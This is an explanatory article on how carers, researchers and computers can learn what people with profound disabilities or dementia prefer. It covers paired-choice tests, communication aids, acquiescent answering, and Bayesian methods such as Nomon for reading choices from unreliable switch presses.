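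Miller and colleagues suspected that the ranking depended on how much of each item a child received. A child who chose a sweet got a piece of it, and a child who chose a toy got 30 seconds with it. The team tried longer turns with the toy. Abby and Joey never chose the toy for 30 or 60 seconds, but chose it every time for 90. They went back to the sweet when the team cut the turn to 60 seconds, and to the toy when it restored 90. Kyle still chose a quarter of a sweet over 90 seconds with the toy. He switched to the toy only when the team cut the piece to a sixteenth. When they tried the smaller piece again on his last day at the school, he chose the toy just once.

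A statement such as "Abby prefers sweets to her Slinky" is therefore incomplete without the amount of each she was offered. Staff can avoid much of the problem by ranking foods and activities separately and letting each turn last about as long as it would in daily life. The kind of leisure item matters too. Miller and colleagues cite a study that included iPads and similar devices, in which food outranked leisure items for fewer than half of the participants.

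The choices on offer can also leave out what the person wants most. Anna, the 96-year-old in *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, at first spent less than 5% of her free-access sessions with any of the items and never touched the book. She talked to the researchers instead. They then began each session with ten minutes of conversation before telling her they had papers to fill out. After this change, she spent an average of 58% of the session with the book, with a range of 4% to 82%. She probably wanted company, but staff who saw only the first sessions might have concluded that hardly anything interested her.

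People who understand that someone is offering them a gift may also choose out of politeness. In the same study, Dorothy asked how much the researchers were selling the items for. She picked the drawing materials third, fourth or fifth in the standard sessions, but the researchers found them unused on their next visit. They then told her that the items were already paid for and that nobody would mind if she disliked them. After that, she picked drawing only once, as her last choice, while the rest of her ranking stayed much the same.

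### Preferences change

A correct ranking can go out of date. Butler and Graff (2021), in *Stability of Preference and Reinforcing Efficacy*, gave four people with developmental disabilities paired tests every month for a year. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is about 0 for unrelated rankings.

| What the test offered | Average correlation from one month to the next | Average correlation between the first test and the last, 12 months later |
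|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Leisure items | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Social interaction | 0.50 | 0.33 |

When the correlation between two rankings is 0.2, the second keeps little of the first one's order. Suppose a woman's first test ranks six activities A, B, C, D, E, F, and a test a year later ranks them B, D, E, A, F, C. The rank correlation is 1 − 6S ÷ (n³ − n), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared changes in rank. Here, S is 28 and n is 6, so the correlation is 0.2. Activity A has dropped from first to fourth, and C has dropped from third to last.

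Other studies are more encouraging. Green and colleagues concluded in 1991 that the preferences they identified were likely to last. Zhou (2001), in *Longitudinal analysis of leisure-item preferences*, tested 22 people twice, about 16 months apart, and everyone's two lists of five favourites had at least one item in common. That is a low bar, because two lists of five drawn at random from a menu of ten would share two or three items on average. Stability also seems to vary from person to person, and Hanley, Iwata and Roscoe (2006), in *Some Determinants of Changes in Preference Over Time*, noted that nobody knew why.

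Part of the apparent change comes from the tests themselves, since an unreliable test gives different results even if the person's tastes stay the same. *A Comparison of Preference-Assessment Methods* (2016) repeated four kinds of test with six people. Rankings were more consistent across repetitions when items were offered in pairs or rows than when people had free access to them. In a 2021 review of 20 studies, MacNaul and colleagues found rankings most stable with paired tests and with gaps of 8 to 30 days, according to the abstract given in Behaviorist Book Club's *A systematic review of research on stability of preference assessment outcomes*.

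If the four people Butler and Graff studied are typical, a device that stores someone's favourite activities should check them again well before a year has passed. Stored food preferences would probably stay accurate for longer. A check could be as simple as offering last month's favourite alongside something that used to rank low.

### The favourite may only be the least bad

A paired test will usually rank one item first even if the person dislikes every option. In the one-switch study, one of the six adults, a blind man, kept music on for 3% of the time when the switch controlled only music. When the alternative was a device that blew scents toward him, he kept the music on for 99% of the time. Saunders and Saunders suggest that he may have found the scents unpleasant and chosen music to avoid them. A carer who saw only the 99% might wrongly conclude that he liked music very much.

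Also testing each item alone, as this study did, helps to reveal such cases. Researchers can also watch for signs of happiness, usually smiles, laughs and happy sounds, and signs of unhappiness, usually frowns, grimaces and crying. In *Pre-Session Assessment of Preferences for Students with Profound Multiple Disabilities* (2000), testers offered four students four items each in a two-minute test and treated the item that made a student smile or laugh longest as preferred. Students don't have to reach for anything, and the test can distinguish an item they enjoy from one they merely put up with.

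Some people show few such signs, though. In Spevack and colleagues' study, these signs made up 85% of one boy's passive approaches, but looks or turns made up 96% of the girl's and 93% of the other boy's. For the first boy, the team also counted calming down after being agitated, which a tester with a standard list would have missed. Carers can help by describing how the person usually shows pleasure or distress. In the dementia study, the researchers and carers filled in a form for this, the Disability Distress Assessment Tool. The researchers planned to stop a session if they saw any of the signs on it, but never did.

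The cause of a smile can also be unclear. Anna showed signs of happiness 0.2 to 0.3 times a minute in the standard sessions and 0.4 to 0.5 times a minute in the sessions that followed a chat. She may have been enjoying the book, or she may still have been cheerful from the chat. To find out, staff could give her the same chat on several days and put out the book on only some of those days.

### Do carers already know?

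Much of this testing is needed because people who know someone well cannot always say what that person likes. *Identifying Reinforcers for Persons with Profound Handicaps* (Green, Reid and colleagues, 1988) compared staff opinion with the results of a single-item test for seven people and found that the two did not match. The researchers then tried items as rewards with five of the seven. Items the test had identified usually worked, but items staff had recommended worked only if the test had identified them too. The 1991 study also found that carers' opinions did not match test results.

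The teacher of the three children in Spevack and colleagues' study had worked with them for three years on average. The correlations between her rankings and the children's were 0.05, 0.32 and −0.08, which is little better than guessing. Written plans are more accurate, but still unreliable. Reid, Everson and Green tested a sample of the preferences listed in the personal plans of people with profound multiple disabilities. According to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, 33% were strong preferences and 42% were moderate ones. The other quarter were neither, and two of the people often avoided some of the things listed as preferences in their plans.

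Agreement was much closer in the dementia study. Its four participants named seven kinds of item they liked, and their carers independently named six of them. For three of the four participants, something they or their carers had named also ranked near the top in the tests. But Luka's carers named cards, which he ranked low, and Dorothy's top items included a puzzle, which neither she nor her carers had named as a favourite.

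Several differences between the studies probably explain this. All four people with dementia spoke in full sentences, so they could have told their carers what they liked, whereas the teacher in Spevack and colleagues' study had to infer the preferences of children who barely moved. The carers' task was also easier, because naming a few favourites requires less knowledge than ranking 12 activities, some of which, such as sniffing an unlit candle, a carer may never have seen the person try. The researchers chose the test items from what the participants and carers had named, so the tests were unlikely to reveal a favourite nobody had thought of. They also counted broad matches, such as Nina naming newspapers and her carer naming magazines.

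When the test and the carer disagree, the carer isn't necessarily wrong. A test that records only looks and turns may rank items poorly, and the teacher may have been right about the boy who pressed as often for the hand rub as for the torch. The 1988 study is stronger evidence that carers can be wrong, because it tried the items out as rewards and the test's choices worked better than the staff's. Even so, Green and colleagues found in 1991 that carers' suggestions sometimes improved on the standard set of 12 items, and Fisher and colleagues later found the same for families' suggestions.

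### Objects and activities only

All these tests depend on letting someone try an option briefly, taking it away and offering it again. This works for juice, music and head rubs, but not for most large decisions. A tester cannot present two care homes for five seconds each, or let a woman try an operation and then undo it. Many of the consequences also come months later, so she would have to imagine them to choose. If she looks longer at a photograph of one home than at one of the other, she may just like the flowers in the picture.

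The researchers in the dementia study used supported decision-making, not a choice test, to find out whether people agreed to take part. Supported decision-making means helping someone make and express a decision instead of making it for them. Each person got information in plain language, chose someone to support them, had time to think and ask questions, and could withdraw later. The researchers also explained themselves again and asked for agreement at the start of every session. All of this depended on conversation. If someone can't have a conversation, whoever has to decide about moving her can still learn from a choice test that she loves music and avoids loud rooms, but not whether she wants to move.

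## How do people who use communication aids choose, refuse and confirm?

People who can answer questions, even with one small movement, can express a view on things nobody can hold up in front of them, such as a new care worker or a move next spring. The physical way someone operates a communication aid, which therapists call an access method, affects how long an answer takes and which mistakes are likely.

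### Ways of answering

The simplest method is a yes/no signal. *Communication with Children with Severe or Profound Intellectual Disabilities*, a guide for parents from the British charity Cerebra, gives the example of a blink or an arm movement for yes and something different for no. The drawback is that somebody else has to think of the questions. If a carer has a list of 64 possibilities and each answer rules out half of those remaining, six answers will find the right one. But if the carer reads each answer correctly only 90% of the time, the chance of getting all six right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The carer should therefore check the final result with the person.

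In partner-assisted scanning, a partner reads out the options and the person signals when they hear the one they want. Suppose a woman who looks up to mean yes is deciding what to do on Saturday. Her partner first reads the whole list so that she knows the options: the cinema, swimming, her sister's house, something else, none of these. The partner then reads it again, pausing for the same time after each option, until she looks up. She can spell a word in the same way, with the partner reading out groups of letters and then the letters in the group she picks. The method needs no equipment, and a partner who sees her begin to move can wait for her to finish. But the partner may unknowingly pause slightly longer after the option they expect her to choose.

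A computer can do the scanning instead. It highlights the options in turn, and the person presses a switch to select the one that is lit. The computer pauses for the same time on each option, but a late press selects the wrong item. Slowing the scan reduces these errors but makes every message take longer.

With eye gaze, a camera tracks where the person is looking, and the computer selects an item once they have looked at it for a set time, perhaps a second. If the set time is too short, the computer will select things they were only reading. A low-tech version uses a clear plastic board with letters or pictures around the edge. The partner holds it up between them and follows the person's eyes.

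People who can't read often use symbol boards, choosing pictures by pointing or looking at them. As with recorded messages, they can only say what somebody else has provided. *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) explains that many aids start with the words typically developing children use most and add more personal words later. A board might therefore have symbols for "more" and "go" but not for "boring".

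In Talking Mats, a method developed at the University of Stirling in the 1990s, people sort pictures by how they feel about what each one shows. A scale runs across the top of a mat, usually from a thumbs-up through "unsure" to a thumbs-down. A conversation partner hands over one picture at a time and asks an open question, such as "How do you feel about swimming?" The person puts the picture under part of the scale, or looks at where it should go. At the end, the partner goes over the mat with them, lets them move any picture, and photographs the result.

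A person using the mat can put every picture under the thumbs-down, whereas in a paired test an option can come first merely because it is the least bad. But a tidy mat doesn't prove that the person understood the scale. The partner usually picks the pictures, so it helps to include blank cards for anything the partner has missed.

### How slow the aids are, and what their users want

*It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech can exceed 150 words a minute, while some text-based aids produce about 2. At those speeds, "I'd rather stay here than move in with my brother" takes four seconds to say and five minutes to type.

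Scanning is slow. Suppose a screen has 36 characters in six rows of six. The computer highlights each row for a second until the user presses the switch, then does the same with each character in that row. If all the characters are equally common, reaching one takes an average of 3.5 seconds for the row and 3.5 for the character. That makes about 8.6 characters a minute, or fewer than two five-letter words. Word prediction and putting the common letters near the top left both speed this up, but a switch still carries little information per minute. Some software also treats each press as uncertain evidence, so one letter may take several presses.

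People who use communication aids adapt by saying less. Griffiths and colleagues note that users of speech-generating aids mostly reply in one or two words and seldom start a topic. Frisch and colleagues note that using an aid can cause fatigue and eye strain, and that correcting errors can take up much of a user's time. A user may therefore accept a sentence that is only close to what they meant. If someone answers "fine" to a question about their care home, that may be their whole opinion or only the part they had the energy to type.

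Griffiths and colleagues report that AAC users seem to welcome AI that speeds up typing. Users also want to express their personality and identity, chat with friends in words that suit their age and background, and tell stories about their lives. Most aids, however, work best for predictable exchanges, such as ordering a coffee. Frisch and colleagues cite research in which users often gave priority to voice quality and a regional accent. Some users would like a familiar partner to suggest words during a conversation, as long as they make the final choice.

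A system that relies only on the requests someone makes through an aid may learn a narrow range of their preferences. It could learn how a woman takes her coffee but not that she finds her day centre dull, because she has no quick way of saying so.

### Making sure that yes means yes

Practitioners start by finding out whether the person has a reliable yes and no. One way is to ask ten simple questions whose answers the communication partner already knows, such as "Is your name Ana?" The correct answer is yes for five and no for the other five, in a mixed order. Someone who always answers yes will get five right, and someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. The check is worth repeating on another day because tiredness and illness can change the result. Even a perfect score shows only that the person can answer easy factual questions.

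Some people can refuse something before they can answer no to a question. The checklists in Cerebra's guide for parents have separate entries for saying no, disliking something and rejecting it. In the guide's invented example, six-year-old Thomas pushes things away or turns his body from them. Carers should respect such a refusal even if the child would not understand the question "Do you want this?"

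When a partner offers a list, it should include "none of these" and "something else". Without them, a person who dislikes all the options has to pick one or stay silent. The two answers mean different things, because after "something else" the partner needs to keep looking for what the person wants. The partner also has to wait for an answer, and Cerebra advises then waiting a bit longer.

Another safeguard is to ask the opposite question as well. This is especially useful for the man who has only a head switch, because he has no separate signal for "no". The voice assistant in his room could ask him to press if he wants the window open, wait, and then ask him to press if he wants it shut.

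| "Press if you want it open" | "Press if you want it shut" | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Presses | Does not press | He wants it open |
| Does not press | Presses | He wants it shut |
| Presses | Presses | He presses whatever the question, pressed once by accident, or changed his mind |
| Does not press | Does not press | He doesn't mind, is asleep, can't press, or doesn't understand |

If the assistant asked only the first question, it would treat the responses in the third row as a request to open the window and those in the fourth as a request to leave it shut. It should also change the order of the questions from one evening to the next, in case he tires after the first question or always presses when he hears the second.

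Repeating a question can lead a person to change a correct answer, though, because they may take the repetition as a sign that they were wrong. A summary on Behaviorist Book Club describes a study of 30 taped police interviews with young people with intellectual disabilities. About four in ten changed an answer when the officer repeated a question, mostly from a correct detail to a wrong one. This happened after leading or yes/no questions but not after open ones. A partner can reduce the pressure to change an answer by explaining beforehand that they ask every question in two ways.

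Finally, the partner reads the message back, ideally repeating the person's own words before checking the interpretation: "You said 'brother' and 'no'. Do you mean that you don't want to live with your brother?" If the partner reads back only the interpretation, a tired person may agree to it even if they meant that they don't want their brother to visit.

### Do people with intellectual disabilities say yes to everything?

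Acquiescence is the tendency to answer yes whatever the question. In the early 1980s, the American psychologist Carol Sigelman and colleagues reported that people with intellectual disabilities often did this in interviews, and they advised researchers to avoid yes/no questions in general. But the same researchers found that people gave appropriate answers to more yes/no questions than either/or questions, and usually found open questions even harder. Choosing between pictures was about as easy as answering yes or no.

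Later research is less clear about how common acquiescence is. *The adaptation of self-report measures* (Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 49 studies on questioning people with intellectual disabilities. It found conflicting evidence on whether acquiescence is more common in this group than in other people, and whether it increases with the severity of the disability.

The disagreement is partly about whether the cause lies in the person or in the interview. *Questioning the answer* (Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues, 2010) describes an interview, published by the psychologist Mark Rapley, in which a woman called Anne answers no to a question. The interviewer needs "never", "sometimes" or "usually" for the form, so offers her each in turn. Anne keeps to her answer after the first two, but changes it after the third. Rapley called this "pseudo-acquiescence", because she may have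 realised that the interviewer would not accept a plain no.

*Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* gives two similar examples from a study of 29 adults with mild to moderate disabilities in the north of England. A man whose support staff chose his clothes every morning said he was "quite happy" with that, but when the interviewer asked if he would rather pick his own, he said he would. He may have meant at first that he was happy in general. Another man, asked what a character in a picture story should do, twice indicated that he didn't know. He then agreed when the interviewer suggested that the character could go and listen to a stranger's music, and agreed again when the interviewer suggested not going. His first answer, that he didn't know, was probably the right one to record.

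Reversed questions give a rough measure of the problem across a group. Suppose 100 residents answer two questions, and 80 say yes to "Are you happy here?" while 30 say yes to "Are you unhappy here?" These add up to 110, so at least 10 people said yes to both, and as many as all 30 who said they were unhappy may have. Between 50 and 70 people therefore consistently said they were happy, compared with the 80 counted from the first question alone.

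The format of a question can make biased answers less likely. Kooijmans and colleagues rated how well the evidence supports each piece of advice they found.

| Advice | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions are the most widely understood | "Do you like swimming?" | High |
| Offer "don't know" as an answer | "Yes, no, or don't know?" | High |
| Ask for detail in a second step | "A little or a lot?" | High |
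| Offer about three points on a rating scale | "Never, sometimes or often?" | High |
| Follow a yes or no with an open question | "What do you like about it?" | Moderate |
| Replace yes/no with either/or | "Do you like it or hate it?" | Low |

Open follow-up questions work only for people who have enough language to answer them. Either/or questions can't be answered with yes, but some people always choose the last option they hear. An interviewer can look for this spoken equivalent of a side bias in the same way, by swapping the order of the options. *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability* also describes people who say no to everything, whom a check for excessive yeses would miss.

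Simple wording also helps. According to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, people are more likely to give a biased answer when a question is mentally demanding. The interviewer in the English study therefore asked "Do you hate broccoli?" rather than "Do you not like broccoli?", although the wording felt harsh.

How someone answers can also be informative. One woman in the English study answered yes loudly, nodding, when the interviewer asked whether couples could hold hands, spend time together, cuddle and kiss. When the interviewer asked about sex, she stopped smiling and said no. The no makes it more likely that she meant the four yeses. The interviewer generally discarded a yes or no unless something else supported it, such as an explanation or a clear change of expression. A device that stores only which button someone pressed would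 lose that evidence.

Most of this research involved people with mild or moderate disabilities who could speak. In an American survey from 2008–2009, interviewers asked 11,391 adults who used disability services about their own lives, and nobody else could answer for them. The interviewers judged that 62.1% answered, understood the questions and were consistent, according to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club. Most people answered either nearly all the questions or hardly any, so a few trial questions could show whether an interview is likely to work. For someone who can't answer them, observing what they choose and avoid is likely to be more informative than rewording the questions.

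### Time to find out what one thinks

Waiting longer during a conversation helps a person who already has an answer, but some people first need time to form one. Griffiths and colleagues describe this as a "dual time problem", which one of them, Laura Hrastelj, identified in her research with children who were learning language through communication aids. The children need extra "micro" time within a conversation to produce a message. They also need "macro" time beforehand, with more experiences and chances to think, because they may not yet have an answer, especially when asked for an opinion rather than a basic want or need.

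Pilnick and colleagues found a case of this in England, where they recorded eight meetings at which teachers, parents and social workers planned school leavers' move to adult services. At one, a young man called Stephen was invited to add something to the agenda, and after a pause he said he couldn't think of anything. His parents had nothing to add either, and his father said he hadn't known what was going to happen. When his father later brought up transport, he learned that the meeting didn't cover it. A visit to a college and a talk about the meeting the week before might have helped Stephen, whereas an extra minute to answer probably wouldn't have helped much.

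Experience also affects whether an answer reflects what someone would want if they were free to choose. In the English interview study, a woman who lived in a home was not allowed in the kitchen, because staff would get into trouble if a resident got burned. When asked whether she would like to go in, she immediately and loudly said no, explaining that you mustn't get told off by the staff. Reversing the question or reading her answer back would probably have confirmed it, since she was sure of the rule, but her answer doesn't show whether she would enjoy cooking. Another resident, who had done all her own cooking before she moved, could compare the home with another way of life, and said it was the wrong place for her because she was too independent.

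An AI system could easily mistake a lack of macro time for indifference. If a woman answers "don't know" whenever it asks about living somewhere else, it should not conclude that she has no preference and stop asking. It could suggest that someone take her to spend an afternoon in another home, then ask again.

### When two people build the answer

The methods described so far suggest a sender-receiver model, in which a person has a message in mind and the aid carries it to a listener. Many AAC specialists prefer the idea of co-construction, in which the person and their partner work out the meaning together from words, gestures, looks and the situation. *Before the Technological Fix* (Ibrahim, Griffiths and colleagues, 2026) reviews 65 papers on AI and AAC, of which 43 treated the problem as partly technological and only 11 considered timing and relationships in conversation.

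Griffiths and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a speech therapist and a child with a communication aid look at a photograph of the child. The therapist asks how the child felt that day, and the child selects "nervous". The therapist points to the aid and asks who the story is about. The child selects "me", and the therapist repeats this and writes it down. Then the therapist points to someone else in the photograph, and the child selects "Mom". The child chose all three words, but the therapist's questions shaped the story. Without them, the child might have selected only one word, or none.

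This leaves room for the partner's ideas to enter the message. If the therapist later writes, "I was nervous, but Mom made me feel better," the second half is a guess, but readers would attribute it to the child. Griffiths and colleagues accept that authorship may matter less in a face-to-face conversation, where both people can see how they reached the meaning. They worry more about written text, because readers can't see that process. They point to facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the person's hand at a keyboard, and warn that messages written by AI could raise the same doubt about authorship.

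Co-construction is safer when the person can easily reject what the partner suggests. If the child can reliably say no, and has corrected the therapist before, then a yes to "Did Mom make you feel better?" is some evidence that she did. If the child accepts every suggestion, the therapist should keep only the child's three words. Recording who contributed what also helps a later reader separate the child's "nervous" from the sentence the therapist built around it.

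Information from other people can clarify an answer without replacing it. In the English study, a woman complained that staff had stopped her from seeing her friends at the pub on Fridays. The interviewer couldn't work out what had happened and, with the woman's permission, asked a staff member. The staff member said two clubs had asked her to stay away for a while because she had blown kisses at men and danced close to them in ways that caused offence. This helped the interviewer understand her story, but the interviewer still recorded her view as she had expressed it, that she found the ban restrictive and wanted to see her friends.

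## How can a computer infer a choice from a few unreliable signals?

A carer who brings the wrong drink because of one stray press will probably ask twice next time, and will trust the answer if the two presses match. A computer can do the same, but it needs a rule for how much each press counts. The standard one is Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for how far new evidence should change a belief.

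### From one press to near certainty

Suppose a woman with a tremor has a switch that she pushes one way for yes and the other way for no. Every afternoon, a computer asks whether she wants tea. The only other drink is coffee, so no means she wants coffee, though a real system should also offer "neither". She pushes the switch the way she intends 80% of the time.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

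odds after the press = odds before the press × (chance of this press if she wants tea ÷ chance of this press if she wants coffee)

For a tea press, the fraction in brackets is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If the computer starts with no idea which she wants, the odds of tea are 1 to 1, and a tea press makes them 4 to 1, or 80%. A second tea press makes them 16 to 1, or 94%, and a third makes them 64 to 1, or 98%. A coffee press divides the odds by 4, so one press of each returns them to their starting value.

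Multiplying like this is correct only if the mistakes are independent. Mistakes caused by a tremor roughly are. But if the switch has jammed, or if she thought the question was about the television, three matching presses may be the same mistake repeated, and the computer would still report 98%. Asking again after a few minutes, with the directions for tea and coffee swapped, gives better evidence than three quick repetitions.

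### How much one press can carry

Engineers measure the information in a signal in bits. One bit is what a perfectly reliable answer provides when yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If each answer has a probability *f* of coming out wrong, it carries at most

1 + *f* log₂ *f* + (1 − *f*) log₂ (1 − *f*) bits.

For the woman's switch, *f* is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.28 bits. *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices* (Williamson, Quek and colleagues, 2020) takes the reciprocal of the formula to find how many presses a user needs for each bit that gets through correctly.

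| Presses that go the intended way | Bits per press, at most | Presses per bit, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 65% | 0.07 | 15 |

These are averages over a long series of presses, and no method can beat them. Picking one of 64 possibilities takes six bits, so with answers that were 90% reliable, the carer needed at least 11 on average, and six were too few. At 80% reliability, the carer would have needed about 22.

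Most software deals with mistakes by offering an undo button. This works badly with an unreliable switch, because the undo press can also go wrong. Williamson and colleagues designed a method that doesn't need one. The computer lays out the options along a line and marks the point that divides the total probability in half. The person signals which side of the mark their option is on, and the computer updates the probabilities and moves the mark. A wrong press moves the mark away from the person's option, but later presses bring it back. In an experiment with people, the method achieved 50–70% of the theoretical maximum.

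### What the computer believed beforehand

The computer will rarely start from even odds. It may have data showing that the woman usually drinks tea, or that most people her age do. The probability it assigns to each answer before she gives any signal is called a prior. If the prior for tea is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of tea. One coffee press cuts them to 2.25 to 1, which leaves tea at 69%. A second coffee press makes coffee the more likely choice.

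| Coffee presses in a row | Tea, starting from 50% | Tea, starting from 90% | Tea, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 2 | 6% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 2% | 12% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3% | 28% |

A correct prior improves overall accuracy, but not equally for every choice. Suppose the woman really does want tea on nine afternoons out of ten, and the computer takes one press and then brings whichever drink is more likely. With the 90% prior, it brings tea whatever she presses, so her switch has no effect, and it is right on 90% of afternoons. Without the prior, it follows the press and is right on 80%. Anyone comparing overall accuracy would choose the version with the prior, but that version is always wrong on days when she wants coffee, while the version without it is right on four out of five of them.

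The problem gets worse if the computer counts every tea it brings as a tea she wanted, because the prior then rises without any new evidence from her. Designers can avoid this by updating the prior only from choices she has confirmed. They can also store the prior separately from the evidence in her presses. Two coffee presses in a row favour coffee by 16 to 1 whatever the prior is, and a carer who sees that figure in the record can tell she was asking for something unusual.

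### When yes comes too easily

The tea example assumes that both answers are equally reliable, but a no is stronger evidence than a yes when someone tends to say yes whatever the question. Suppose a man says yes 90% of the time when yes is true, and 60% of the time when it is false. His yes multiplies the odds that yes is true by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. His no divides them by 4, because he says no 10% of the time when yes is true and 40% of the time when it is false. From even odds, a yes raises the computer's estimate to 60%, while a no lowers it to 20%. It would take four independent yeses to outweigh one no.

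Asking the opposite question also helps. If the man says yes to "Do you want the window open?" and no to "Do you want it shut?", the odds that he wants it open are multiplied by 1.5 × 4, or 6, which raises the computer's estimate from 50% to 86%. If he says yes to both, the two answers cancel and the estimate should stay at 50%.

These calculations require an estimate of how often he wrongly says yes, and that estimate may be poor. A check with ten questions includes only five whose true answer is no. If he says yes to three of them, the best estimate is 60%, but anything from about 15% to 95% is compatible with that result. More questions on other days would narrow the range. Williamson and colleagues recommend a margin for error. They set the system to expect somewhat more mistakes than the calibration found, which makes it slower to reach a conclusion but less likely to reach a wrong one.

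### Turning paired choices into a scale

Bayes' rule handles one question at a time. To combine many choices between pairs of items, as in a paired-stimulus assessment, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a strength, *s*, and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose a tester offers a boy three pairs of items, 15 times each, and he chooses as follows.

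| Pair | What he chose | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Music or juice | Music 11 times, juice 4 | Music 10 times, juice 5 |
| Music or fan | Music 11 times, fan 4 | Music 12 times, fan 3 |
| Juice or fan | Juice 11 times, fan 4 | Juice 10 times, fan 5 |

The predictions use strengths of 4 for music, 2 for juice and 1 for the fan. A computer finds these strengths by adjusting them until each item's predicted number of wins matches the actual number, which was 22 for music, 15 for juice and 8 for the fan. The prediction for each pair is within one choice of the actual result, so the formula describes the boy's choices well.

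Unlike win counts, fitted strengths can also predict the boy's choice from a pair that nobody has offered him. If a hand massage loses to juice two times out of three, its strength is about 1, and he should choose music over it about 80% of the time. A tester with 16 items could therefore skip many of the 120 pairs. However, the strengths are only relative. Doubling all of them changes no prediction, so they can't show whether the boy likes any of the items or just dislikes music least.

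The formula also assumes that it doesn't matter which side each item is on. According to *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), a basic property of an ideal model of choice is that swapping the order of two options does not change which one a person selects. Someone with a side bias violates this assumption. One way to correct the formula is to multiply the strength of whatever is on the left by a bias, *b*. Suppose *b* is 3 and a boy chooses between juice, with a strength of 2, and the fan, with a strength of 1. He takes the juice 86% of the time when it is on the left and 40% of the time when it is on the right. If the tester always put the juice on the left and left *b* out of the formula, juice would seem six times as strong as the fan when it is really twice as strong. The computer can estimate *b* only if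 the tester varies the sides and records them.

Fatigue is harder to correct for because it makes mistakes cluster. Suppose the boy tires after 30 of the 45 trials and then takes items at random. If the tester left all the juice and fan pairs until last, the boy would take each item about half the time, and the formula would give them about equal strengths. Mixing the order of the pairs would spread out the random choices, but all three strengths would still look closer than they are. Either way, the computer would overstate its confidence, because it would treat all 45 choices as informative when only 30 were. Thirst causes a similar problem, because after ten sips of juice the boy may want the next one less. Fitting the formula to each half of the session separately would help reveal both problems.

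### Nomon: selecting only when confident enough

*Fast and Flexible Selection with a Single Switch* (Broderick and MacKay, 2009) describes Nomon, a program that applies Bayes' rule to the timing of presses on a single switch. It was designed as an alternative to scanning, in which one late press selects the wrong row. Each option on the screen, such as a letter or a whole word, has a small clock beside it. The clock hands all turn at the same speed but point in different directions. The user watches only the clock beside the option they want and presses the switch when its hand reaches noon.

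After each press, the program estimates how likely each option is from where its hand was and how accurately this user normally presses. It learns the user's usual delay, so someone who usually presses a fifth of a second late doesn't have to correct for it. It also uses a prior from a language model, which makes common letters and words more probable. It then moves the hands so that those of the most likely options are far apart, and the user presses again. In the original version, the program selected an option once it was 99 times as probable as the runner-up. Designers can set a higher threshold for actions that matter more than typing a letter.

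A user can still choose a letter that the prior makes unlikely, but it takes more presses. Suppose *e* starts out four times as probable as *r*, and each press fits the letter the user wants five times better than it fits the other. If the user wants *e*, the odds in its favor reach 20 to 1 after one press and 100 to 1 after two, which is enough. If the user wants *r*, the odds in its favor are only 5 to 4 after one press, and the user needs four presses.

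In Broderick and MacKay's study, 16 people without motor difficulties wrote with Nomon and a commercial scanning program, using a joystick trigger. They used each program for four blocks of about 14 minutes. In the last block, they wrote 5.8 words a minute with Nomon and 4.3 with scanning, making Nomon 35% faster. Broderick, who had more than ten hours' practice with each program, reached 9.3 words a minute with Nomon and 5.9 with scanning.

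People who use switches every day often react more slowly than this. In *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon*, Bonaker, Vertanen and colleagues (2022) therefore had 13 people who don't normally use switches operate one by leaning to the side in front of a webcam, which raised their average reaction time from 0.35 to 1.05 seconds. After eight sessions of practice or testing, participants typed 15% faster with Nomon than with scanning. They were also 36% faster with Nomon when picking from 60 small pictures, but needed 3.5 presses per picture, compared with 2.2 for scanning. Typing was slower with both methods when a phrase contained a word missing from the language model's vocabulary. With Nomon, it fell from 3.5 words a minute to 2.3.

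*A Usability Study of Nomon* (Bonaker, Nel and colleagues, 2023) describes the most relevant test, which involved seven people with motor impairments from conditions including cerebral palsy, muscular dystrophy, stroke and spinal injury. Four of the six people who did the picture task were faster with Nomon than with scanning, and the other two were about equally fast with both. Of the six who typed, one was faster with Nomon, two were faster with scanning, and three were about equally fast with both. Nomon's advantage in typing speed was largest among people without motor difficulties and mostly disappeared among its intended users, although seven people are too few to settle the matter.

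Six of the seven still preferred Nomon. This may be partly because it involves less waiting. In the picture task, one woman waited an average of 2.8 seconds between presses with Nomon and 6.0 with scanning. Nearly everyone also made fewer corrections when typing with Nomon. But Nomon needed 1.18 more presses per picture on average, and the man who preferred scanning said pressing so often was frustrating. Another participant develops acid reflux when she concentrates on pressing precisely, and the reflux causes more stray presses, so each extra press can make her later ones less reliable.

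A better prior would reduce the number of presses, but only for text that the language model predicts well. Frisch and colleagues suggest that software could give the language model less weight when corrections become more frequent. This would help someone who is trying to write an unusual name, because each correction is evidence that the prior is wrong.

### Which question to ask next

When answering is tiring, a computer should choose its questions carefully. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) studies this problem with robots that learn what someone wants by offering two options at a time. For example, a household robot may need to know how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. A common method chooses the question expected to rule out the most possibilities, so it might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could answer reliably.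 The paper also proves that this method gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

Their alternative scores each question by the information it should provide:

expected information = uncertainty about what the person will answer − uncertainty that would remain even if the computer knew what the person wanted

The first part is large when the computer can't predict the answer. The second is large when the person would struggle to tell the options apart or to give the answer they intend. A good question is therefore one the person can answer reliably when the computer can't predict what they will say. "Would you like to go out or stay in?" may be a better first question than "Would you like to leave at two or at half past?", even if the computer is equally unsure of the answer to both.

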